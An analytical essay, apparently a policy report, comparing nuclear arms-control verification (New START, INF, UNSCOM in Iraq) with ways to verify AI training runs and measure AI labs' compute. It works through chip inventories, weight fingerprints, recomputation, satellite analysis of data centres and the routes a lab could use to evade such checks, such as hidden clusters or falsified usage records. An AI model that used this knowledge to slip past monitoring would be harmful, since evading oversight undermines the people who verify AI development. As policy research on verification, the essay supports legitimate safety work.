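When negotiators wanted a simpler treaty, they cut cooperative checks and kept satellite monitoring. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to replace START, ended the permanent watch on Russian mobile missile production and required fewer notifications. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a hostile comparison of the two treaties, finds that the only START verification provisions to survive more or less intact were the reliance on national technical means, such as satellites, and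 the joint compliance commission.

New START allowed each side 1,550 warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 18 inspections a year, fewer than START. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that ten of the 18 combined two kinds of visit that START had kept separate, and that Russia had less than half as many sites to inspect as under START. The two countries made 328 inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law. These took place over about nine years, so both countries used nearly their whole quota.

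The inspectors' most valuable job was to count the warheads on a missile. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes the procedure. The inspectors picked one deployed missile, and the host exposed its front section with a cover over each warhead. The inspectors counted the bumps under the covers and compared the total with the number the host had declared for that missile. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, they could check it with a radiation detector. The covers hid the design of the warheads, but Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on an American submarine missile, the Trident, might also conceal more than eight warheads.

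Inspectors were worse at counting mobile launchers. After they named a base, the host country had an hour before it had to stop all movement there, and American inspectors noticed that Russia often used the hour to drive launchers out.

Inspections stopped in 2020, and in early 2023 the State Department warned that their absence threatened its ability to verify the limit on deployed warheads. Yet in January 2025 it still had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. American intelligence could apparently detect a large build-up without inspectors, but it could not check how many warheads were on a particular missile.

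Inspection also helped the intelligence agencies by giving them some firm numbers to test their estimates against. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, said that "from an intelligence perspective only" the country was better off with New START than without it, in remarks quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Intelligence presumably helped the inspectors too, since the inspecting side chose which base to visit and could consult satellite pictures first.

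So inspection added to spying and hardly replaced it. Even its supporters were a little uneasy about how useful it was to intelligence agencies. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) accepts that verification often provides extra security information, but argues that this is not a legitimate reason to put a provision in a treaty. A host government has to trust that its rival agrees.

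### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

Iraq had good reason not to trust the inspectors it admitted in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States could not have checked this alone. Iraq had hidden the scale of its nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards it concealed parts of that programme and most of its work on biological weapons. The inspectors learned of this hidden work only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

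The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam by helping his opponents inside Iraq. Coe and Vaynman, drawing largely on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

The places inspectors most needed to see were also the ones that mattered most to Saddam's safety. His palaces were numerous and large enough to hide a weapons programme, but he lived in them, and an inspector would have learned how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office ran Saddam's personal security and also had the job of concealing Iraq's weapons work, so inspectors needed to question its staff and search its buildings. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. On captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would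 endanger the regime.

American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might also be worried about his own survival, but senior officials mostly missed this. The American agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, based almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because Iraq was so good at hiding things.

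The United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Its investigators then found that Iraq had no banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

The American inference was wrong but understandable, since Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and officials had caught it only by luck. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and there would have been no war. This is less certain, because Washington was working to remove Saddam throughout the decade and might have gone to war even after a clean report. Inspectors would also have had to stay indefinitely, given what Iraq intended to do when sanctions ended.

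Iraq is still the best evidence that the Soviet fear of inspectors was reasonable. Khrushchev had called Open Skies espionage, and American negotiators spent years offering precautions against inspectors who might spy. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but the CIA still used them to spy. This weakens the argument that having a neutral body carry out inspections avoids the trade-off between transparency and security.

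The Soviet Union had two protections Iraq lacked. Its own inspectors were visiting American bases, so the United States would have lost something by abusing the arrangement. It also had thousands of nuclear weapons, and nothing an inspector saw at Votkinsk would have helped anyone overthrow the government in Moscow.

### A missile that inspectors never saw

INF inspections ended in May 2001, so the United States had only its own intelligence to rely on when it began to suspect that Russia was breaking the treaty. American officials raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, accusing Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. They did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, and they waited another year to explain publicly why they thought it broke the treaty.

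Podvig and Woolf explain that the INF Treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. A country could test one of these from a fixed launcher on land, even over a long distance, but could not then put the same missile on a mobile launcher. The United States accused Russia of flying the 9M729 more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and later testing it over shorter distances from a mobile one. Russia apparently replied that the long-range tests used a different missile. Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence was, by all indications, convincing, but Washington shared it only with some NATO allies.

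Russia also had complaints, the most serious being that the United States had put missile defence interceptors on land in the Mk-41, a launcher that the US Navy also used for cruise missiles. The United States denied that this broke the treaty but failed to reassure Russia.

In January 2019 the Russian military displayed the 9M729's canister and said that the missile's range was less than 500 kilometres. This was unlikely to settle the dispute, because looking at a canister can't establish a missile's range, and the argument was about which missile Russia had fired in tests years earlier. A closer inspection might even have helped the Americans by confirming that the 9M729 was the missile Russia had tested. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended six months later.

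Inspectors would probably not have found the 9M729 even if inspections had continued after 2001, because their job was to check the removal of missiles from the 1980s at sites that the two governments had listed. Intelligence did find the missile, but the United States lacked evidence that it was willing to show to Russia.

Two earlier disputes had ended better. In 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress visit the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk. They agreed that it would be poor at guiding missile defences, but doubted that it was much use for tracking objects in space, which the Soviet Union said was its purpose. In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar, partly because the United States had said the Senate would otherwise be unlikely to approve START.

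The second dispute, over Russia's RS-24 missile, never fully developed because the United States chose not to object. START banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required any new type to be substantially different from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested what was essentially its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads on it, and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. This allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The joint commission agreed that a red-painted box on the RS-24's canister would be enough to tell the two missiles apart.

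The RS-24 was arguably a bigger breach than the 9M729, and the two governments settled it with a painted box because both wanted START to continue. By 2018 neither was committed enough to the INF Treaty to do anything similar. Russia had expressed doubts about the treaty, and the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general.

### The end of New START

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic, but neither meant to end them. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States declined to renew the pause, and in August it announced that it would send an inspection team. Russia then exempted all its sites from inspection. It said that Western travel and visa restrictions prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States, but the United States denied this. In November Russia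 called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to start.

On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Western specialists had helped Ukraine attack the bases of Russia's long-range bombers with drones. "And so now they also want to inspect our defence facilities?" he asked, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia suspends participation in New START Treaty* (2023).

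This was close to the Soviet argument of 1955, that inspection would help an enemy to aim. It was stronger in one way, because in 2023 the bases were under attack and the United States was giving Ukraine intelligence. But Russia had already given the Americans the coordinates of those bases under the treaty, and satellites could photograph them. An inspector might have added some detail about damage or defences, which would have done Russia real but fairly small harm in the war.

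Russia's other actions suggest that the danger from inspectors was not its main reason. Six months earlier it had been complaining about visas. The meeting it cancelled was in Egypt, where Americans could not have inspected a Russian air base. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) lists several further grievances, including the way the United States had converted some of its submarine launch tubes and bombers to non-nuclear use. The Russian foreign ministry said openly that it could not separate arms control from the rest of its relations with the West. Bugos quotes the analyst Andrey Baklitskiy as calling the suspension "a political decision".

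Russia promised to stay within New START's limits, but it stopped sending the data that would have helped the Americans check. The United States withheld its own data in March 2023 and stopped its daily notifications in June. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year after the treaty ended. According to a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

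New START's ban on interfering with satellites expired with the treaty, as The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned. The two countries had agreed to this ban in one treaty after another since 1972. The satellites are still flying, but New START no longer forbids either country to blind them or hide its missiles from them.

### Had the old conditions gone?

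Some of the conditions that made inspection acceptable in the 1980s still held. Russia and the United States each had about 1,700 deployed warheads, so neither had much reason to fear a disarming first strike by the other. Satellites had improved greatly but still could not show what was inside the nose of a missile, so the technical case for inspectors was about as strong as in 1987.

The political conditions had changed. Podvig and Woolf note that most experts think better relations between Washington and Moscow made the INF Treaty and START possible. Gorbachev had wanted agreements enough to overrule his generals, whereas Putin was fighting a war against a country that the United States was arming. The United States had also withdrawn from two treaties with Russia in 2019 and 2020, and was increasingly worried about China, which was building up its nuclear forces and had no part in New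 START.

The war also made inspection somewhat riskier for Russia, because its enemies could immediately use what an inspector learned. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off therefore explains part of Russia's refusal, but the break in relations came first and made the trade-off worse.

The pandemic mattered because every inspection, unlike a satellite pass, needs the two governments to cooperate. Once the visits stopped for a reason both sides accepted, Russia could end them by not agreeing to resume them.

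### Checking from orbit by agreement

Three months before New START expired, Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Korda, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a way around the problem that they call "cooperative technical means". Each country would make its weapons easier for the other's satellites to see, and neither would send inspectors.

The two countries would keep New START's limits, exchange data again and promise not to interfere with satellites. The watching side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed over. To show how many warheads a missile carried, a crew would remove the nose cover and leave the warheads in view. Alternatively, the treaty could count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, much as SALT II did. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large painted codes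 so that analysts could tell them apart.

Parts of this are old. START already let each side ask the other to display its mobile launchers and heavy bombers in the open for satellites, and the INF Treaty let satellites see into some missile garages. Today's satellites are better and more numerous, and radar satellites can detect vehicle tracks on sand. Loading an SS-18 into its silo takes about 12 hours, so a country whose satellites pass over more often than every 12 hours has a good chance of detecting the loading.

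Satellite pictures have limits, though. Morić and Korda examined a commercial picture, with a resolution of 30 centimetres, of a submarine with its hatches open. They could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or only the seals that keep water out. Government satellites are sharper: in 2019 President Trump published a secret picture of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts worked out that the American satellite could capture details of 10 centimetres or less. Even at that resolution, a picture cannot show whether a warhead is real or a dummy, or what is inside a storage bunker. Morić and Korda suggest that inspectors could start by visiting bunkers that the owner says are empty, if relations improve enough to allow visits again.

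They claim in one place that their scheme could match the transparency of New START, but elsewhere that it would at first be less likely to catch cheating. The second claim is more believable, because a host that can choose what to put under a satellite has more room to deceive than one with inspectors standing beside the missile. But the scheme would probably catch any build-up large enough to matter, and it would expose much less collateral information, because nobody can recruit an agent or measure a warhead from orbit.

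The scheme might not bring Russia back. Russia stopped sharing data and attending meetings as well as admitting inspectors, so removing the inspectors deals with only one of its objections. It also doesn't address the American wish to include China, though it might suit China better than New START would have, since China is very secretive about its nuclear forces and could join an informal version without signing a treaty. Morić and Korda expect Beijing to become more willing to talk as it grows more confident that its forces could survive an attack, which is roughly what happened with the Soviet Union.

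### Since the treaty expired

Two days after New START ended, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all. In late September a Kremlin spokesman called talks "long overdue", while President Trump wanted China to take part (The News International, *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?*, 2026).

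On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first, although Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that the statement had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three countries currently have no agreed limits on their long-range nuclear forces for inspectors to check.

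## What can a rival learn about a hardened AI lab, with and without permission?

American satellites could count Soviet silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside. Similarly, an analyst can use satellite pictures of a data centre to estimate its computing power, but cannot see what the chips are calculating. A rival government would have to learn that from spies, whom a hardened lab would keep out, or from the lab itself.

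### Five levels of security

In 2024 RAND, the institute that had studied the threat to American bombers 70 years earlier, published a scale of five levels for protecting model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended it to training methods. A lab at each level can probably stop a particular class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
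|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

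The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year but only a handful of the fifth, so a hardened lab would need level 5 security. That level would not guarantee protection, since RAND defines it as security that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations of the fifth kind.

AI companies are a long way from this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading ones at roughly level 3. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-led a task force on level 5, guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3. Both are informal estimates by outsiders, but the companies do not claim much more. AI Lab Watch points out that Anthropic's security standard for its advanced models does not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company.

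Recent lapses have not required a sophisticated attacker. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, unauthorised users reportedly reached the model through a contractor's access. A month earlier, an error in Anthropic's website system had revealed information about the model too soon.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* suggests how hard the next steps are. In May 2026 the company doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much such security would slow people down. It had not tried to build matching physical security.

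At level 5, researchers could work on the most sensitive methods only inside isolated, shielded buildings. They could not work from home, would face limits on travel, and might have to live on site. Each would know only part of the work. Such a lab would resemble Votkinsk more than a software company. Thiergart thinks that dividing the work this strictly would reduce productivity too much and that hardly any leading engineers would agree to move to the desert. The task force still wanted American labs to have the option of level 5 by about 2028.

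### Weights, methods and progress

Lab security protects model weights, training methods and information about a project's progress. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but weights are large files that a lab can keep on a few well-guarded servers.

Training methods are the techniques that make models better or cheaper to build. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use stolen methods, but can apply them to successive models. Methods are also harder to protect because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. Specialists whom RAND consulted said that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing methods, and the specialists worried most about human sources.

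Knowledge of progress can be even more compact. An employee could report in one text message that the lab has a model able to do most of its own research. A rival can therefore follow a company's progress even if the company protects its weights very well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods. That would stop most attempts to steal its models, but a foreign intelligence service could still learn about its work.

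Under an arms agreement, a rival would need to know about a lab's progress, but usually only part of it. To check a limit on the size of training runs, the rival needs to know how much computation each run used. To check a limit on what models can do, it needs test results. It doesn't need the weights or the methods for either check, so these would be collateral information.

In practice the separation is incomplete, because methods determine what a given amount of computation can produce. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a lab could match today's largest permitted run with an eighth of the computation. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need to know something about each other's methods to set it sensibly.

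### Measuring a data centre from orbit

A large AI project is difficult to hide completely. It needs buildings, electricity, cooling and many chips from a few suppliers. It also has to hire people, and it may release models that anyone can test. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, finds data centres through news reports and satellite pictures, then looks for building permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling is especially useful to analysts because the large chillers that keep the chips from overheating are hard to conceal.

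Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can measure without permission. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied commercial satellite pictures of three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They left out the northern group because it had few cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average. Four finished buildings in the other two groups had dense cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and from that estimated that the servers could use up to 286 megawatts.

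They then had to work out which buildings were running. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. By August 2026 three of the four buildings appeared to be operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry with dated pictures of the site, puts their power use at 170 megawatts. This figure assumes that servers fill about 76 per cent of the racks, a rate reported for the surrounding district.

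To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B. Together they are equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a standard for comparison. The 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

That is too uncertain for checking a precise limit, but good enough for many other purposes. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity on the central estimate, and about eight times on the highest. The pictures also give plenty of warning, because Horinger's buildings have taken about two years on average from the first work on the shell to roughly full operation.

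Finding all of a country's chips is harder than measuring one campus. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger accounted for only about 11 per cent of them, so an analyst would have to look elsewhere for the rest. Measuring sites from outside is also fairly new. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that several organisations were doing it before anyone had published a baseline assessment of what the images could and could not show.

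Satellite pictures cannot show what the servers at Horinger are computing. Huawei's documents suggest that the servers are suitable for both training and running large models, and the cooling towers look the same in either case. Satellites also cannot detect a new method that gets more performance from the same chips.

Outsiders also cannot see unreleased models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it trained many exploratory versions of this sort. The public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it in a risk report, and a secret government project would be unlikely to publish such a report.

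### Deterrence and the observability problem

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, missiles. This threat would deter states from seeking dominance, but it works only if rivals can watch each other's AI projects well enough to detect an attempt.

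AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that rival states often could not tell whether the other was trying to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly everything). The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss an important new design and fail to act in time.

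The commentary gives four reasons for expecting such mistakes. Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter just as much. A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret it. The work may be spread across many labs and sites. The spying needed to follow a rival's progress can also be used to steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to treat it as hostile.

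Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. The model was competitive with leading American ones, although DeepSeek had spent much less on training. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the company's $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model, V3, and that analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek was also not a hardened lab, and it published technical reports on its models. American officials were surprised partly because they had not paid enough attention, rather than because they had no way to observe the company.

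The commentary considers a takeoff in "minutes, hours, or days", which would leave a rival no time to act on a warning. If progress takes months, the rival can at least see new data centres being built, but it has to guess what they are for. Hardening would remove its spies and leave the buildings in view, so its guesses would be less accurate. American analysts were in much the same position in 1960, when they estimated the Soviet missile force from what Soviet factories could probably build.

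### One declared training run

Consent could fill some of this gap. Daley outlines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. The declarations would give each country warning without restricting what either could train. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare records from labs and cloud companies with chip inventories and other evidence.

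Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a lab plans to use 50,000 H100s for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If the lab uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the total is:

50,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The lab therefore has to declare the run, giving the site, the start date, the number of chips and the expected amount of computation.

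The secretariat would first check the chip inventory. Each government would list its covered chips by serial number and location, and inspectors could check randomly selected racks at a data centre. The secretariat would also compare the list with chipmakers' sales records. A government would have to explain any chip found away from its listed location, as with an SS-20 found away from its declared base.

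During the run, the cluster would produce *usage records*. Once an hour, for example, the lab would compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which is a short number calculated from the file, and send it to the secretariat. Nobody could recover the weights from the fingerprint, but if the lab later presented different weights, their fingerprint would not match. The records would have to cover every chip on the inventory, including those the lab says are idle or serving customers, because a cheating lab would hide an undeclared run there.

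A lab could still send false records from the start. To catch this, the secretariat could repeat some of the training, which is called *recomputation*. It would pick a few hours of the run at random. For each hour, the lab would bring the code, the training data and the weights from the beginning and end of the hour to a facility that both governments trusted. Computers there would check the weights against the fingerprints, then repeat the hour's training to test whether this gives the same result.

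A 90-day run lasts 2,160 hours. If the lab had falsified 5 per cent of those hours, checking 60 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. A facility with 5,000 H100s would need about 25 days for the 60 checks, and could spread them over the run.

The results would rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chips add them. The secretariat would have to accept small differences but reject any large enough to hide cheating.

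The lab could also do its secret training on undeclared chips. The secretariat would look for these with satellite pictures, electricity data and sales records, and could ask for access to a suspicious site. But the lab would not need many chips. About 16,000 H100s, or roughly 21,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, could reach the threshold in 90 days. Those 21,000 chips would be a little over 2 per cent of the number Huawei had sold by March 2026, so an inventory that was 97 per cent complete could still miss a violation. At Horinger's efficiency, the hidden cluster would use around 34 megawatts, less than a single AI building on the campus, so satellites might well photograph it without anyone realising what it was.

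Two other kinds of evasion would be even harder to deal with. A lab could split a run between several companies or countries, so a real agreement would need help from other states with large numbers of chips. It could also use better methods to train a more capable model while keeping the run below the threshold, which would not break any rule.

Some of the pieces already exist:

| Check | What exists in late 2026 | What needs development |
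|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Outside estimates of sales and of chips at large sites | A shared register, and a way to trust chipmakers' records |
| Usage records | Prototypes that companies use on their own systems | Equipment that a hostile government could not secretly alter |
| Recomputation | The basic method | A facility that both governments trust, and rules for small differences |
| Search for undeclared clusters | Satellite pictures and analysis of cooling equipment | Reliable detection of smaller or scattered clusters |

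Anthropic has built one of the prototypes, which checks that the answers its models give to customers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company also began adding digital signatures to all the text moving between its internal systems. These signatures have already exposed one harmless fault. But Anthropic controls the building and the machines, whereas under an arms agreement the owner of the machines might be cheating with a government's help.

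Hardening a lab would make some of these checks easier. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, so it can catch spies, thieves and misbehaving models. A foreign secretariat would want many of the same records. But a lab that cuts its cluster off from outside networks cannot transmit them every hour, and it will not want to attach a device a rival helped design. Someone might have to carry the records out of the building after both sides had examined them.

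Checks also have to work during a training run, with a quick way to follow up suspicious results. Daley points out that a secretariat gives no warning if it discovers a banned run only after the lab has trained and copied the model. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the nuclear test ban treaty's verification system. Daley wants shorter rounds of testing for AI, and suggests they could begin unofficially or in parallel national exercises before governments settle their negotiating positions.

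### Can the checks keep secrets?

A training cluster may also serve customers, analyse intelligence or support the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe warned about this combination of poor distinguishability and high integration. Daley's answer is *filterability*, the requirement that checks separate evidence of compliance from everything else and that the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers a promise to ignore secrets insufficient, and the CIA's use of United Nations inspection teams in Iraq is a good reason to agree.

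The scanner at Votkinsk came close to meeting this standard because inspectors could tell a permitted missile from a banned one by measuring one length through a closed canister. A training run has no equivalent measurement, and each proposed check exposes something different.

A rival could use the chip inventory to choose targets. If states are threatening to sabotage each other's data centres, a complete list of locations is as sensitive as a map of Soviet bases was in 1955. Satellite images have already revealed many of the largest sites, so the list would add the most information about smaller ones. It could also reveal how quickly a country could bring its chips together for an emergency project.

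Fingerprints would reveal very little about the weights. Detailed usage records are riskier, because they could show how often a lab runs experiments, how often its chips fail and which sites do secret government work.

Recomputation is the most dangerous check, since the lab has to hand over its weights, data and code. The facility could release only a "match" or "no match" for each sample and destroy everything else. Both governments would then have to trust the building, its staff and its chips. Neither an American nor a Chinese lab would be willing to load its best model onto the other country's hardware. Recomputation would also make the facility a tempting target, so it would need its own level 5 security.

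Cryptography might reduce the need for this trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a lab could use one to prove that a run stayed below a limit without showing anyone the weights. Daley accepts that such a proof can firmly limit what it reveals, if its assumptions hold. But he says that filtering out secrets while monitoring a whole country's computing, against a hostile state, is still conjecture. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which is a useful start but far from a working agreement.

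Daley also argues that better analysis can make monitoring more dangerous as well as more effective. An AI system that can find a hidden training run in electricity data and satellite pictures can use the same data to work out a lab's research schedule. It could also combine apparently harmless compliance reports with data on hiring, publications and chip deliveries. The inspected state also has to worry that its rival might keep its records and learn more from them with future systems. It may therefore provide less data just as its rival gets better at detecting cheating.

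This is a serious objection to handing over detailed logs. It is weaker against a narrow answer such as "match", because no analyst can recover details that the answer doesn't contain. Some of what Daley treats as a leak is also information the agreement is meant to disclose. A lab that declares a large run tells its rival when it will train a major model and roughly how big the run will be. It could reasonably expect to keep the smaller experiments between large runs secret.

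Even if every check worked, the rival would know how much computation the lab had used, but not what the finished model could do. Some newer models gain abilities when they use more computation to answer a question, without another training run. To measure a model's abilities directly, the rival would have to test it. Testing it would expose the lab to another attack on RAND's list, in which someone copies a model by asking it enough questions.

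## Would sealing AI labs push governments towards inspection?

Suppose American AI companies hardened their labs so well that Chinese intelligence could no longer follow their work. There is an argument that this would eventually bring inspectors into the labs. It has four steps:

1. Hardening blinds the rival government.
2. The rival plans for the worst, because it can no longer rule the worst out.
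3. Its reaction, such as a crash programme or a threat of sabotage, also hurts the country with the hardened labs.
4. That country offers inspection to calm its rival down.

The Cold War is a fair test of this argument, because the Soviet Union began it as a closed country facing a frightened rival. The first three steps roughly describe the years from 1955 to 1961. But the Soviet Union did not agree to regular inspection of its forces until 1986, by which time the United States had other ways to observe them.

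### Fear without inspectors

Soviet secrecy hid the country's missiles from the United States until the first satellite photographs arrived in 1960. A hardened lab could keep its work secret for longer. Satellites could photograph Soviet missiles because the launchers stood outdoors, but a new training method exists only in code and in people's heads. A rival would still see the lab's buildings, though, and could estimate the number of chips inside.

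The bomber and missile gaps show how a government can exaggerate a threat it cannot see. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) gives the general reason: the more damage a technology could do, the harder it is for a government to leave the worst cases out of its planning. Panda and McKeon add that fear of a Soviet first strike never really left American thinking. American satellites were counting Soviet silos for most of that time, which complicates the argument that such fear comes from not being able to see. Satellites could not show what Moscow meant to do with its missiles, and neither could inspectors have.

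A government that can't see into a rival's labs may also underestimate their progress. American officials underestimated DeepSeek even when its work was fairly easy to follow. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips. If Chinese labs sealed themselves off, an official who believed this might well relax and not press for inspection.

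Secrecy gave the small Soviet missile force some protection, but the American reaction to it hurt the Soviet Union, which was well behind the United States by 1961. Similarly, a country that seals its labs would make them harder for a rival to steal from, but would also alarm that rival more.

The argument fails because American fear did not lead the Soviet Union to offer much inspection. When that fear was greatest, the Soviets offered only flights over thinly settled land and three visits a year to the sites of tremors that might have been nuclear tests. They mostly responded by building the missiles that the Americans had wrongly believed they already had. By the time they accepted inspectors, they had parity with the United States and a leader who could overrule the generals.

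The SS-20 fits the argument better, because satellites could not count it reliably. NATO answered with the Pershing II, which frightened Soviet leaders, and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors in the treaty that removed both missiles. But NATO deployed the Pershings because the SS-20s existed, and would probably have done so even with an exact count. The Soviet Union also first responded to the Pershings by leaving the talks.

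Iraq was under far heavier pressure in the 1990s than the Soviet Union ever was, and it still obstructed inspectors who might have helped someone overthrow Saddam Hussein. West German officials in 1967 saw some advantage in being inspected, because it would reassure Moscow and the inspectors would learn little about the West German army. In these two cases, what inspectors would see incidentally seems to have mattered more than how frightened the other side was.

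### What hardening does to a bargain

Coe and Vaynman's model gives the same answer in the invented numerical example used earlier, where state A watches state B, which has promised not to arm. A deal is worth 10 to the two states together, while conflict is worth 9.2 (5 to A and 4.2 to B), so a deal saves 0.8. B's temptation to cheat is 0.584.

Suppose A's spies can detect 80 per cent of failed attempts to arm. What B expects to lose by cheating is then:

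0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) × 0.8 ≈ 0.605

This is more than 0.584, so B keeps its promise without inspectors. If B hardens its labs and the chance of detection falls to 50 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.432. B would then cheat, so A will not make the deal.

It is possible to work out who pays for this. While the spies were still effective, A had to give B at least 0.584 ÷ (0.9 × 0.84), or about 0.77, of the 0.8 that the deal saved, because a smaller reward would not have kept B honest. B therefore loses nearly all the benefit when the deal collapses:

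| Situation | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Spies detect 80 per cent, deal without inspectors | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B hardens and admits nobody, conflict | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| B hardens and admits inspectors who learn little else | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| B hardens, but inspectors would learn a lot, conflict | 5.0 | 4.2 |

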